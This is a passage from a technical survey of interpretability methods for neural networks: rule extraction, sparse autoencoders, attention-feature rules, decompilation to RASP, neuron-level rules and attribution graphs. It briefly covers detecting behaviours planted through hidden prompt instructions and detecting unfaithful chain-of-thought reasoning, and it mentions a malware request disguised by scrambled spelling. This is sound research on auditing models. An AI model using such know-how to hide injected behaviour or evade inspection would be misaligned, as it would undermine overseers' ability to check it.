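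A longer list of rules can be less faithful to the network. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two methods of extracting rules from networks that classify the nodes of a graph, not text. On one dataset, 77 rules from the first method matched 90.7 percent of the network's predictions, while 318 rules from the second matched 78.6 percent.

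Language models pose a further problem, because a decision tree needs a fixed set of variables and their inputs and outputs are free text. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, gets around this with a method called RuleSHAP:

1. The model rates thousands of topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, positive or controversial they are.
2. The model writes an explanation of each topic, and software measures features of the text such as its length, readability and subjectivity.
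3. RuleSHAP fits decision trees that predict these measurements from the ratings. It favors properties with high SHAP values, which estimate how much each property contributes to the result.
4. It turns the paths through the trees into rules, discards most of them and ranks the rest by the size of their effect.

To test the method against known answers, Sovrano added a hidden instruction to the prompt whenever a topic's ratings met a chosen condition. In one test, topics that scored at most 2 for being common and at least 3 for being positive triggered an instruction to write several paragraphs. RuleSHAP's top rule for the length of GPT-4o's explanations was:

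IF common ≤ 0.5 AND positive > 0.5, THEN the explanation is longer

The ratings are divided by 5 here, so this is exactly the planted condition. Across five models, RuleSHAP's top rule exactly matched the planted condition in 40 of 70 cases, compared with 22 for RuleFit, the older method it builds on. RuleSHAP did worst on the most complex conditions, such as one that holds for ratings of 1, 3 and 5 but not 2 and 4, where it matched 12 of 30.

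RuleSHAP produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, far too many to read, but the first few identified the topics that had triggered an instruction fairly well. Sovrano measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.76 for the top rule alone and 0.83 for the top ten together. RuleFit scored 0.75 and 0.82, so RuleSHAP's main advantage was in stating the condition exactly.

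Software outside the model decided when to add the instruction, so the test shows that RuleSHAP can find a rule that exists, but not that language models follow such rules on their own. Sovrano also ran the method on unmodified models and found, for instance, that GPT-4o's explanations of common topics were easier to read. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effects of the leading rules went in the expected direction for about 97 percent of new topics. These are reliable patterns in behavior, but Sovrano does not present them as descriptions of the models' internal mechanisms.

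### Early rules from recurrent networks

Before transformers, the usual network for text was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It processes one word at a time and updates a set of numbers called the cell state. Components called forget gates control how much of the earlier state is kept at each update.

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used the cell state to calculate how much each word contributes to a prediction. The score of word j for class i is:

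β(i, j) = exp(W_i · (o ⊙ (tanh(c_j) − tanh(c_(j−1)))))

Here c_j is the cell state after word j, o is the network's final output gate, W_i contains the weights for class i, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The changes from word to word add up to the final state, so the product of all the word scores is the quantity the network converts into a probability for the class. A score above 1 favors the class, and a score below 1 counts against it.

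The formula measures the change when the network reads the word, but later forget gates may erase that change. Murdoch and Szlam's second version therefore applies the later forget gates to the score, so that the score reflects how much of the change remains at the end of the text.

They then looked for phrases that mattered consistently. Candidates were sequences of consecutive words that each scored above 1.1. For each candidate, the program multiplied the scores of its words, averaged the result over all occurrences of the phrase, and took the ratio between the classes. For example, a phrase that multiplies the positive score by 3 and the negative score by 0.5 has a ratio of 6 in favor of positive. High-scoring phrases in Yelp's restaurant and business reviews included "hidden gem" and "never go back there".

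The finished classifier is a ranked list of phrases. It returns the class of the first phrase on the list that occurs in the text. On questions about movies, it uses patterns with a blank, such as "written by ___", and returns whatever fills the blank.

The table shows the accuracy of the LSTM and of the phrase rules based on the second version of the score. Murdoch and Szlam did not report how often the LSTM and the rules gave the same output, but the last column shows the limits that the accuracies set on it.

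| Task | LSTM accuracy | Phrase-rule accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.3% | 86.5% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Movie review sentences | 87.3% | 76.2% | 63.5–88.9% |
| Questions about movies | 80.1% | 74.3% | 54.4–94.2% |

The lower limit applies if the LSTM and the rules never make a mistake on the same input, and the upper limit applies if they share as many mistakes as possible. Murdoch and Szlam describe the rules for the movie questions as approximating the LSTM with less than 6 percent error. That figure is the difference in accuracy between the rules and the LSTM, but the two could disagree much more often.

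Some disagreements between the rules and the LSTM are easy to understand. One positive review calls a film a gorgeous, "breath-taking mess". The LSTM classified it correctly, but the rules labeled it negative because of the word "mess". The rules use phrases extracted from the network but omit how the network combines them with their context.

Other researchers extracted finite automata from recurrent networks. A finite automaton has a set of states, and each symbol in the input moves it from one state to another. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string has an even number of b's needs only two states, and every b switches between them.

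Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues trained a small LSTM, with eight values in its hidden layer, to predict the next symbol in strings from an artificial grammar. They recorded the hidden values after each symbol, grouped similar ones into clusters, and treated each cluster as a state. When a symbol took the network from one state to another, they drew an arrow between the two, labeled with that symbol. They could compare the resulting graph with the original grammar, but this check is impossible when the grammar is unknown, as in their second application, to electrical diagrams.

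### Sparse autoencoder features

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to describe this way. At every layer, a transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. A single number often varies with several unrelated features, because the model represents more features than the list has numbers.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. It is a small additional network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give its standard form:

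z = σ(x · W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z · W_dec + b_dec

The first line converts the original list x into z, which lists the strength of every feature. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The second line uses the remaining features to build x̂, a reconstruction of x. During training, the autoencoder learns weights (W) and offsets (b) that keep x̂ close to x with only a few active features.

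The features come without names, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a person or a language model to summarize them. Liu and Deng object that such a summary shows where a feature appears, but not what the model does with it. They instead used the model's weights to calculate which tokens each feature makes more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features favored a clear group of related tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold".

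That share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples. Still, in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing one of these features changed the prediction of its main token more than removing a comparable feature without a clear group. The remaining features may also matter to the computation without having a simple meaning. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that researchers still debate how well sparse autoencoders work.

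### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) describe features using rules for when they become active, rather than summaries of example texts. They study attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head divides its attention among these tokens in shares that add up to 1. Friedman and colleagues also try to explain these shares, which attribution graphs usually treat as given.

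Two scores determine whether an output feature u becomes active:

attention score(q, k) = d_q · W_Qᵀ W_K · d_k

value score(k) = d_k · W_Vᵀ · u

The attention score measures how strongly feature q of the current token draws attention to feature k of another token. The value score measures how much attending to k raises or lowers u. Here d is the direction of a feature, and the W matrices are the head's weights. To get the activation of u, the head multiplies attention share, feature strength and value score for every feature of every token, then adds the results. A negative total counts as zero.

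The simplest result is a skip-gram rule, which requires one token now and another somewhere earlier. One feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, follows this rule:

IF "If" appears earlier AND the current token is "then", THEN the feature is active

"Then" draws attention to "If" (attention score 0.132), and "If" raises the feature (value score 0.139).

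An absence rule adds an exception. Another feature becomes active at the end of a web address, when "com" follows "://", unless "twitter" also appears. "Com" draws more attention to "twitter" (0.097) than to "://" (0.079), but "twitter" has a value score of −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://". Suppose, for illustration, that all the feature strengths are 1 and that "://" normally gets 80 percent of the attention. If "twitter" takes 60 percent and leaves "://" with 20, the total falls sharply:

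without "twitter": 0.8 × 0.119 ≈ 0.095

with "twitter": 0.2 × 0.119 + 0.6 × (−0.007) ≈ 0.020

Friedman and colleagues call "twitter" a distractor. Someone who read only the texts that activate the feature would see many web addresses and probably miss the exception.

A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. This can happen if the start of the text gets a fixed amount of attention. If each "games" gets the same amount, one occurrence receives 1/2 of the total, two together receive 2/3, and three receive 3/4. A feature that activates only when this share exceeds 0.7 would become active at the third occurrence. Friedman and colleagues found only a few counting rules.

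### How well the attention rules work

There are 24,576 input features, so an output feature could depend on about 604 million pairs. For each output feature, the program keeps the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores. It pairs each of them with the 100 current-token features that draw the most attention to it, which leaves 10,000 pairs. It then ranks the pairs either by multiplying each pair's two scores or by estimating, from a small set of texts, how much each pair affects the output feature. The final description predicts that the output feature is active if any of the top pairs appears in the text.

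Friedman and colleagues tested these descriptions on 100 features from every attention head in GPT-2 small. Precision was the share of rule-matching texts in which the feature was active, and recall was the share of texts with the feature active that matched the rules. The paper plots both as curves without exact values. Recall improved with more pairs, and the second ranking method reached high recall with fewer pairs but had lower precision. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well.

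The test was fairly easy because the active texts were those in which the feature was strongest, while the inactive texts were random and few came close to matching a rule by accident. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favors recall over precision, because such a test is unlikely to catch rules that are too broad. They also set precision to 1 whenever a description matched no texts, which can inflate the scores of very short descriptions.

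In later layers, descriptions needed more pairs and had lower F1 scores. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the sparse autoencoder features may partly explain this. Rules in later layers are also harder to read because their input features depend on earlier computations and need descriptions of their own, whereas input features in the first layer correspond to tokens such as "If".

The paper gives several figures for how common absence rules are, and they count different things:

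| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over a fourth | Features in the first layer that have an absence rule |
| Over a third | Features with a skip-gram rule that also have a distractor, in a passage about the first layer |
| A majority | Features with a skip-gram rule whose strongest pair has a distractor, with no restriction to the first layer |
| 5 to 25 percent | Texts containing a feature's skip-gram pattern that also contain its distractor |

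The first two figures probably differ because the second leaves out features without a skip-gram rule. The third is higher at least partly because distractors become more common in later layers. Only the last figure measures how often the exception could apply in real text. Most of these features therefore have a possible exception, but it could apply to only a minority of the texts that match their rule.

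Friedman and colleagues also tested absence rules by changing the input. They added one to four copies of a distractor to the beginning of texts that matched a first-layer skip-gram rule, and the feature's average activation fell as the number of copies rose. This is better evidence than a correlation, but only about the feature, not the model's final output.

### Decompiling a small transformer

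Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, try to recover a complete RASP program from a transformer. RASP is a programming language whose instructions correspond to a transformer's operations. A program can select positions in the input, combine information from them, transform each position separately and convert the result into scores for the possible outputs. Unlike a graph of one computation, the same program applies to inputs of different lengths.

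The method first translates the transformer into a program with the same behavior. The translation is exact if a simpler linear operation can replace layer normalization, which rescales the numbers between layers. The program has a separate variable for each route that information can take through the network, so it can be enormous. The method then removes parts of the program that barely affect the output and tries to replace the learned numbers with simple operations, such as "select the previous position". Huang and colleagues accept a program if it gives the same output as the transformer, at every position that counts, for at least 90 percent of inputs.

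One four-layer transformer had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. The first step produced a program of 16,201,616 lines, and the second reduced it to three:

1. Calculate each character's share of the string.
2. Use these shares as the scores for the possible answers.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities.

For the string "abbcb", the shares are 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c, so the answer is b.

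One program copies a string that has no repeated characters. It labels every position with the character before it, then finds the position whose label matches the current character and outputs the character there. When copying "DAC", for example, it writes "D", then finds the position labeled "D" and outputs the "A" there. Another program checks strings of nested brackets up to four deep. It allows a new opening bracket if fewer than four are unclosed, a closing bracket if at least one is unclosed, and the end of the string if none are.

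Success depended on whether the transformer had learned a method that also worked on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150:

| Type of task | Worked on longer inputs | Recovered a program | Failed on longer inputs | Recovered a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
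| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The models' mistakes on long inputs, rather than complexity, may explain the failures in the last column. The extracted program had to match the model on these inputs too, and a simple program may be unable to reproduce the mistakes. When Huang and colleagues required a match only at the training lengths, they could decompile some of these models but not others, so at least some seem to lack a simple program even for the inputs they handle well.

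Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program. Each of their transformers learned one narrow task, while a language model learns grammar, facts and many other things from varied text. They think it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks. The copying program supports this idea, because other researchers have found attention heads in language models that do something similar. But the method has not been tried on such a model, and it currently requires an older way of representing positions that most modern models don't use.

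### Tying rules to neurons

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) studies larger models but looks for much narrower rules. Its system, MechaRule, searches for neurons that affect performance on a task and writes rules for when each one matters. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer's feed-forward block adds to the model's internal state, and switching it off means replacing it with its average value.

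On arithmetic, the system works as follows:

1. A language model compares problems that the tested model got right and wrong and suggests properties that might separate them, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". RuleSHAP combines the useful properties into rules that predict success.
2. A faster approximate method selects a shortlist of neurons, about 43,000 in one of the models.
3. MechaRule switches off large groups of neurons. If a group might change at least 20 percent of the answers, either where a rule applies or where it doesn't, the system splits the group in half and tests both halves. It continues until it reaches single neurons.
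4. For each neuron it finds, RuleSHAP fits a new rule that predicts which answers change when that neuron is off.

The researchers tested problems with numbers up to 299. They also used HANS, a language inference test built on sentence pairs with misleading overlaps in wording. For example, "the lawyer near the judge sneezed" contains the words "the judge sneezed" but does not entail that the judge sneezed. The researchers counted a rule as accurate if it had a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of at least 0.70 on held-out problems and applied to at least 0.5 percent of the examples.

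| Task and model | Accuracy before | Neurons with an accurate rule | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 114 | 100% | 72.8% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 12 | 100% | 48.6% |
| Arithmetic, GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 115 | 100% | 11.7% |
| HANS, Qwen2-7B | 61.5% | 23 | 100% | 48.2% |
| HANS, Qwen2-1.5B | 32.3% | 24 | 99.7% | 19.8% |

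In the last two columns, an answer counts if switching off *at least one* of the neurons changes it. Qwen2-7B had 135 such neurons for arithmetic, so each wrong answer had 135 chances to become right. No single change to the model would correct 72.8 percent of its mistakes, and a neuron whose removal fixes one answer may be needed for another. GPT-J's 100 percent covers only its right answers, which made up 2 percent of all the problems.

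The rule counts also need some caution. In Qwen2-7B, 114 arithmetic neurons had accurate rules on the held-out problems, but only 41 did when the researchers both selected and scored rules on all eligible problems. Rules normally do better on the data used to select them, so the held-out problems may have been unusually easy to predict.

To see what the group search missed, the researchers switched off every shortlisted neuron individually for one rule per model. On arithmetic, MechaRule found 456 of the 596 neurons that made enough right answers wrong to count when switched off, including all 89 that changed at least half of the answers in one of the groups. It used 2 to 4 percent as many tests as the individual search. But it found 24 of the 207 neurons that made wrong answers right, because the effects of these neurons often disappeared when MechaRule switched them off together with others.

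A MechaRule rule predicts when removing a neuron matters, but does not describe how the model calculates the answer. The experiments are evidence that a neuron is necessary for certain answers under this kind of removal, but not that it is sufficient or that the rule is the only way to describe its role. Replacing a neuron's value with an average can also change the model's answers by putting the model in an unnatural state.

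### Comparing the methods

These methods are evaluated in different ways, so a higher percentage in one row of the table does not mean a more faithful method. The table leaves out the automata because they describe small networks trained on artificial strings.

| Method | Model | Number of rules | Match with the model | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM phrases | LSTMs with 150 to 512 hidden values | One ranked list per task | 82–91% of outputs on Yelp, inferred from accuracy | None |
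| RuleSHAP | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B; three GPT models | 943–2,316 per model | MCC 0.76 for the top rule | Planted instructions; none inside the model |
| Attention rules | GPT-2 small | About 100 for most features | Predicts features, not outputs | Added distractors, for absence rules only |
| RASP programs | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers | As few as 3 lines | At least 90% of outputs | Removed parts of the computation |
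| MechaRule | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | A small set per neuron | MCC of at least 0.70 for changed answers | Switched off neurons |

The two methods that intervene inside the model support different conclusions. Huang and colleagues remove everything outside the program and check that the output stays the same, which shows that what remains is sufficient for at least 90 percent of inputs. MechaRule removes one neuron, and if the answer changes, the neuron was necessary. The LSTM phrases have neither kind of support. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls their kind of match with the network external fidelity, which concerns only outputs.

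None of the methods produces a short, high-fidelity list of rules for a large language model. The three-line program comes from a transformer that only finds the most frequent character. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features for each. If every feature needed 100 rules, the attention heads alone would require about 29 million rules. MechaRule handles models more than ten times larger than GPT-2 small, but only by limiting each rule to one neuron and one task.

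## Attribution graphs traced inside the model

MechaRule links each rule to one neuron. An attribution graph instead covers a single prompt and shows the influence that many features inside a model have on one another and on the next token. Researchers call the method circuit tracing.

The usual example is a two-hop question. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model answers immediately, so its output doesn't show whether it first identified Texas or had memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

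### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, make a graph in five steps:

1. They replace the model's feed-forward blocks with a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes a block's input and predicts its output, using only a few active features.
2. They run the prompt and record the active features. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real output, they add an error node to make up the difference. They also fix the attention shares and normalization factors at their original values.
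3. They calculate how much each feature influences later features and the output.
4. They prune the nodes and edges that matter least.
5. They group similar features by hand into supernodes, such as "Texas", and label them.

The first two steps produce a "local replacement model", whose output on this prompt is exactly the same as the original's.

In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one:

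output of block ℓ ≈ D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here a(k) lists the strengths of the features that read from layer k, and D(k→ℓ) converts them into a contribution to block ℓ. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

With attention and normalization fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear. The edge weight from a source s to a target t is:

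A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The activation a(s) is how active the source is, and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activity raises or lowers the target's input. The weights of the edges entering a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 10 and that the edges are as follows:

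| Target | Source | Edge weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Dallas | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Texas | State | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Texas | Error node | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Austin (output) | Texas | 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Austin (output) | Say a capital | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Austin (output) | Dallas | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Austin (output) | A feature that opposes "Austin" | −2.0 | 0.2 |

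The "Texas" feature has an activation of 5, the sum of its three inputs. The shares ignore minus signs, so those for each target add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its shares:

Dallas → Texas → Austin = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" has a strength of 0.1. If no other paths connect them, the total influence of "Dallas" on the output is 0.34.

To add up every path in a real graph, Ameisen and colleagues put the shares in a matrix N:

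total influence = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, N contains the one-step paths, N² contains the two-step paths, and so on. By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

The influence score is useful for ranking nodes, but it doesn't predict exactly what removing a node would do. Removing "Dallas" from the invented example would reduce the input to "Texas" from 5 to 2 and the score for "Austin" from 6.0 to 2.6. But if the threshold for "Texas" were 2.5, that feature would switch off and the score for "Austin" would fall to 1.0.

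### Testing the Texas step

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas prompt in Haiku. Their graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", joined by features for "capital" and "say a capital". It also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", which suggests that the model used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

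The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the features' activity in Haiku itself, after choosing the groups and labels. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

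The Sacramento result is strong evidence that the Texas step affects the answer. The effects on other features are less informative because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge when attention is fixed. A real test has to show that the effect continues through later steps to the output. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features to negative values, rather than just switch them off, to change an answer, possibly because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

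### Causal and inferential edges

A WorldTree graph for the same question might contain the facts "Dallas is a city in Texas" and "Austin is the capital of Texas", linked by an edge because both contain the word "Texas". An entailment tree would combine the two facts to support the answer. A reader can check either kind of edge by reading the sentences.

An edge in an attribution graph estimates causal influence. The edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" means that activity in the "Dallas" features increased activity in the "Texas" features on this prompt, not that Dallas is in Texas. If a model wrongly placed Dallas in Oklahoma, a faithful graph would have a strong edge from "Dallas" to "Oklahoma", and checking that edge would require an experiment on the model.

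Some causal edges would make no sense in a justification. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" is not a valid inference, because being in the same state as Dallas doesn't make a city the capital. Lindsey and colleagues also found a feature that made "Austin" less likely just when it was the probable next word. A person explaining the answer would have no reason to mention it, but an account of the model would be less complete without it.

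### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the method, report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own rough judgment, not a benchmark score. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is approximation error. Without error nodes or fixed attention, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by including only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. The local replacement always matches the original on its own prompt, but only because error nodes supply whatever is missing. These nodes have no inputs or readable meaning, so researchers cannot trace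 a path beyond one. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

As with any surrogate, the mechanisms may differ even where the outputs match. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The internal effects of changes to the two models were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over subsequent layers.

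Making a graph easier to read can hide a mechanism. In an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders that each cover one layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this process into fewer steps. If the original model also reinforces these features over several layers, the simpler graph is less faithful.

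Pruning removes more detail. On one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness score of 0.70, while a gentler setting left 236 nodes with a score of 0.87. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Even an unpruned graph normally omits inactive features, although a feature's absence can matter. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so explaining why it answered a question may require knowing why those features were off.

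### Why the model attended to a word

Another limitation is that the original graph treats attention as fixed. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) break down each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens. They found attention heads that favored names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the input these heads received from "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

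The method also improved the explanation of a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. The original graph showed only that the model had copied the letter "B". The new one showed that "correct answer" features drew attention to that option, but error nodes obscured much of how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

To determine which attention heads were responsible for each edge, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. With this change, influence through the feed-forward blocks is no longer linear, so the edges may be harder to interpret or may apply only to the exact prompt. The method also doesn't automatically identify why the model attended to one word rather than another.

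### Automating the labels

Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, and testing it can take longer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let anyone generate graphs for popular open models, which made slow manual labeling a greater obstacle. Manual labeling also affects applications that need many graphs. For example, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare a model's computation with its written reasoning in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*.

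*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) presents a method, first released in November 2025, in which a language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt and fixed rules group features by where they activate. In the variations on the Dallas prompt, one feature responded most strongly to "the" just before "capital city", and the rules labeled it "Say (capital)". The Dallas prompt alone could have suggested that the feature detects the word "is", because it responded to that word there.

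*ADAG*, from April 2026, groups neurons by their causal role. For each neuron, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, calculate how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely next token. They compare two neurons on both measures and combine the similarities with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input × output / (input + output)

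Negative similarities count as zero. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 but an output similarity of 0.1 score only 0.18, so neurons that respond to the same words but promote different answers usually end up in separate groups.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, August 2026) uses the simplest approach, in which GPT-5 mini describes each feature from example texts and the tokens that feature promotes or suppresses. The model then forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups in a final pass. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

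### How the labels were scored

Each team measured something different:

| Method | Test | Automatic | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | Swaps that changed the answer to "Austin" | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 |
| ADAG | Correlation between predicted and actual effects of prompt words | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| ADAG | Correlation between predicted and actual effects on next tokens | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Patel and colleagues, 50 features | Picking the group's feature from ten | 80.8% | 66.6% |
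| Patel and colleagues, 50 features | Picking the five texts that activate the group from ten | 81.7% | 81.8% |

In their test, Birardi and Paulo suppress the features labeled for one state in Gemma 2 2B, amplify those for another, and check whether the model names the second state's capital. Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, 72.8 percent of swaps worked, compared with 0.7 percent for random features from the same layers and 4.2 percent for features chosen only by their influence. The success rate fell to 18.9 percent on questions about painters' first names.

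A swap could use any combination of the city, state and capital groups, and a pair counted as a success if at least one combination worked. Some successes may therefore come from amplifying the answer itself, which would not confirm the intermediate step. The comparison with human labels is also limited, because only Dallas had a human-labeled graph. The groups for the other 49 states were produced automatically in both conditions.

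ADAG scores a label by having a language model predict the group's causal effects from it, then correlating the predictions with the measured effects. The human figures come from an expert's labels for eight groups. The automatic labels had an advantage, because ADAG generated 20 candidates for each label and kept the one that scored highest on this test. Interventions on Llama 3.1 8B offer separate support. Removing a group labeled "capital city first token" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", as one would expect if the model had lost the instruction to name a capital.

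In Patel and colleagues' first test, a language model chooses which of ten feature descriptions belongs to a labeled group. Another model wrote the labels for both the human and automatic groups, so the test compares the groupings, not the wording of human labels. The nine wrong options are features that nobody had grouped. Because people grouped only about 34 features per graph, some of these options may have fit the human groups well, which would lower the human score.

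Their other main result concerns 100 two-hop questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The method found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the relevant features were present but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no relevant features. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The method did less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

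### A causal graph with human words

The edge weights come from the model's computation, but the labels are interpretations. If the features were only numbered, the graph would have the same edges but be nearly unreadable. Labeling one group "Texas" makes the graph resemble an argument a person would give, which can make it plausible even if the label is wrong.

Researchers can easily mislabel a feature when they rely on ordinary text examples. Ameisen and colleagues found numerous such mistakes in their own labels when they checked each addition feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For instance, they had taken a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum that ends in 5. Most topics have no complete set of cases that would expose an error like this.

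Automatic labels have the same weakness. In Patel and colleagues' method, GPT-5 mini receives the original prompt and the likely answers of the model being studied. It can presumably place Dallas in Texas, so its labels may favor the step that a person would expect. In another graph, Gemma adds "Fork" to a sentence about a highway that follows "the North", and features labeled as river-related are active. Patel and colleagues suggest that Gemma was planning ahead to name a river. But highways often follow rivers, so the wording could have activated those features without any plan.

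Interventions can show that a group of features affects the model's answer, but they don't fully test whether the group's label is accurate. Lindsey and colleagues labeled one group "Texas", and one of its features activates on text about Texas law and government. Replacing this group with "California" features would produce "Sacramento" whether the label was "Texas", "Texas government" or "the state that contains Dallas".

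## Testing whether a structured explanation is faithful

One way to test an explanation is to intervene on the model it describes, for example by replacing "Texas" with "California" in the model's internal representations. Most structured explanations come without such a test. Claims that an explanation is faithful can be supported by its match with the model's behavior, the effects of an intervention, or the way the system was built, but often they have no support.

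| Ground | Reason to think the explanation is faithful | Formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | A person wrote the explanation, or a model produced it after answering | WorldTree graphs, EntailmentBank's reference trees, ExplaGraphs, COPA-SSE, QED, GLUCOSE |
| Matching behavior | The explanation predicts the model's outputs | Surrogates, RuleSHAP rules, LSTM phrases |
| Intervention | Changing what the explanation names changes the answer as expected | Anchors and source rules (changes to the input); MechaRule rules and tested attribution graphs (changes inside the model) |
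| Construction | The system computes the answer from the explanation | Formulas passed to a solver, Ye and colleagues' programs |

Traces with named steps have no fixed place in the table, because only an experiment can show whether they influenced the answer.

Matching behavior is weak evidence of faithfulness because two systems can agree for different reasons. An explanation can also help people predict a model's answers without containing much information about that model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5 mini predict how three open models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini saw each model's answer to another question on the same passage, with or without an explanation of that answer. A chain of thought raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while an explanation written after the answer raised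 it by 3 to 4. Llama 3's chains of thought raised it by 24 points for Llama's own answers, but also by 18 points on average for the *other* models' answers. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage, not about Llama.

### Computing the answer from the explanation

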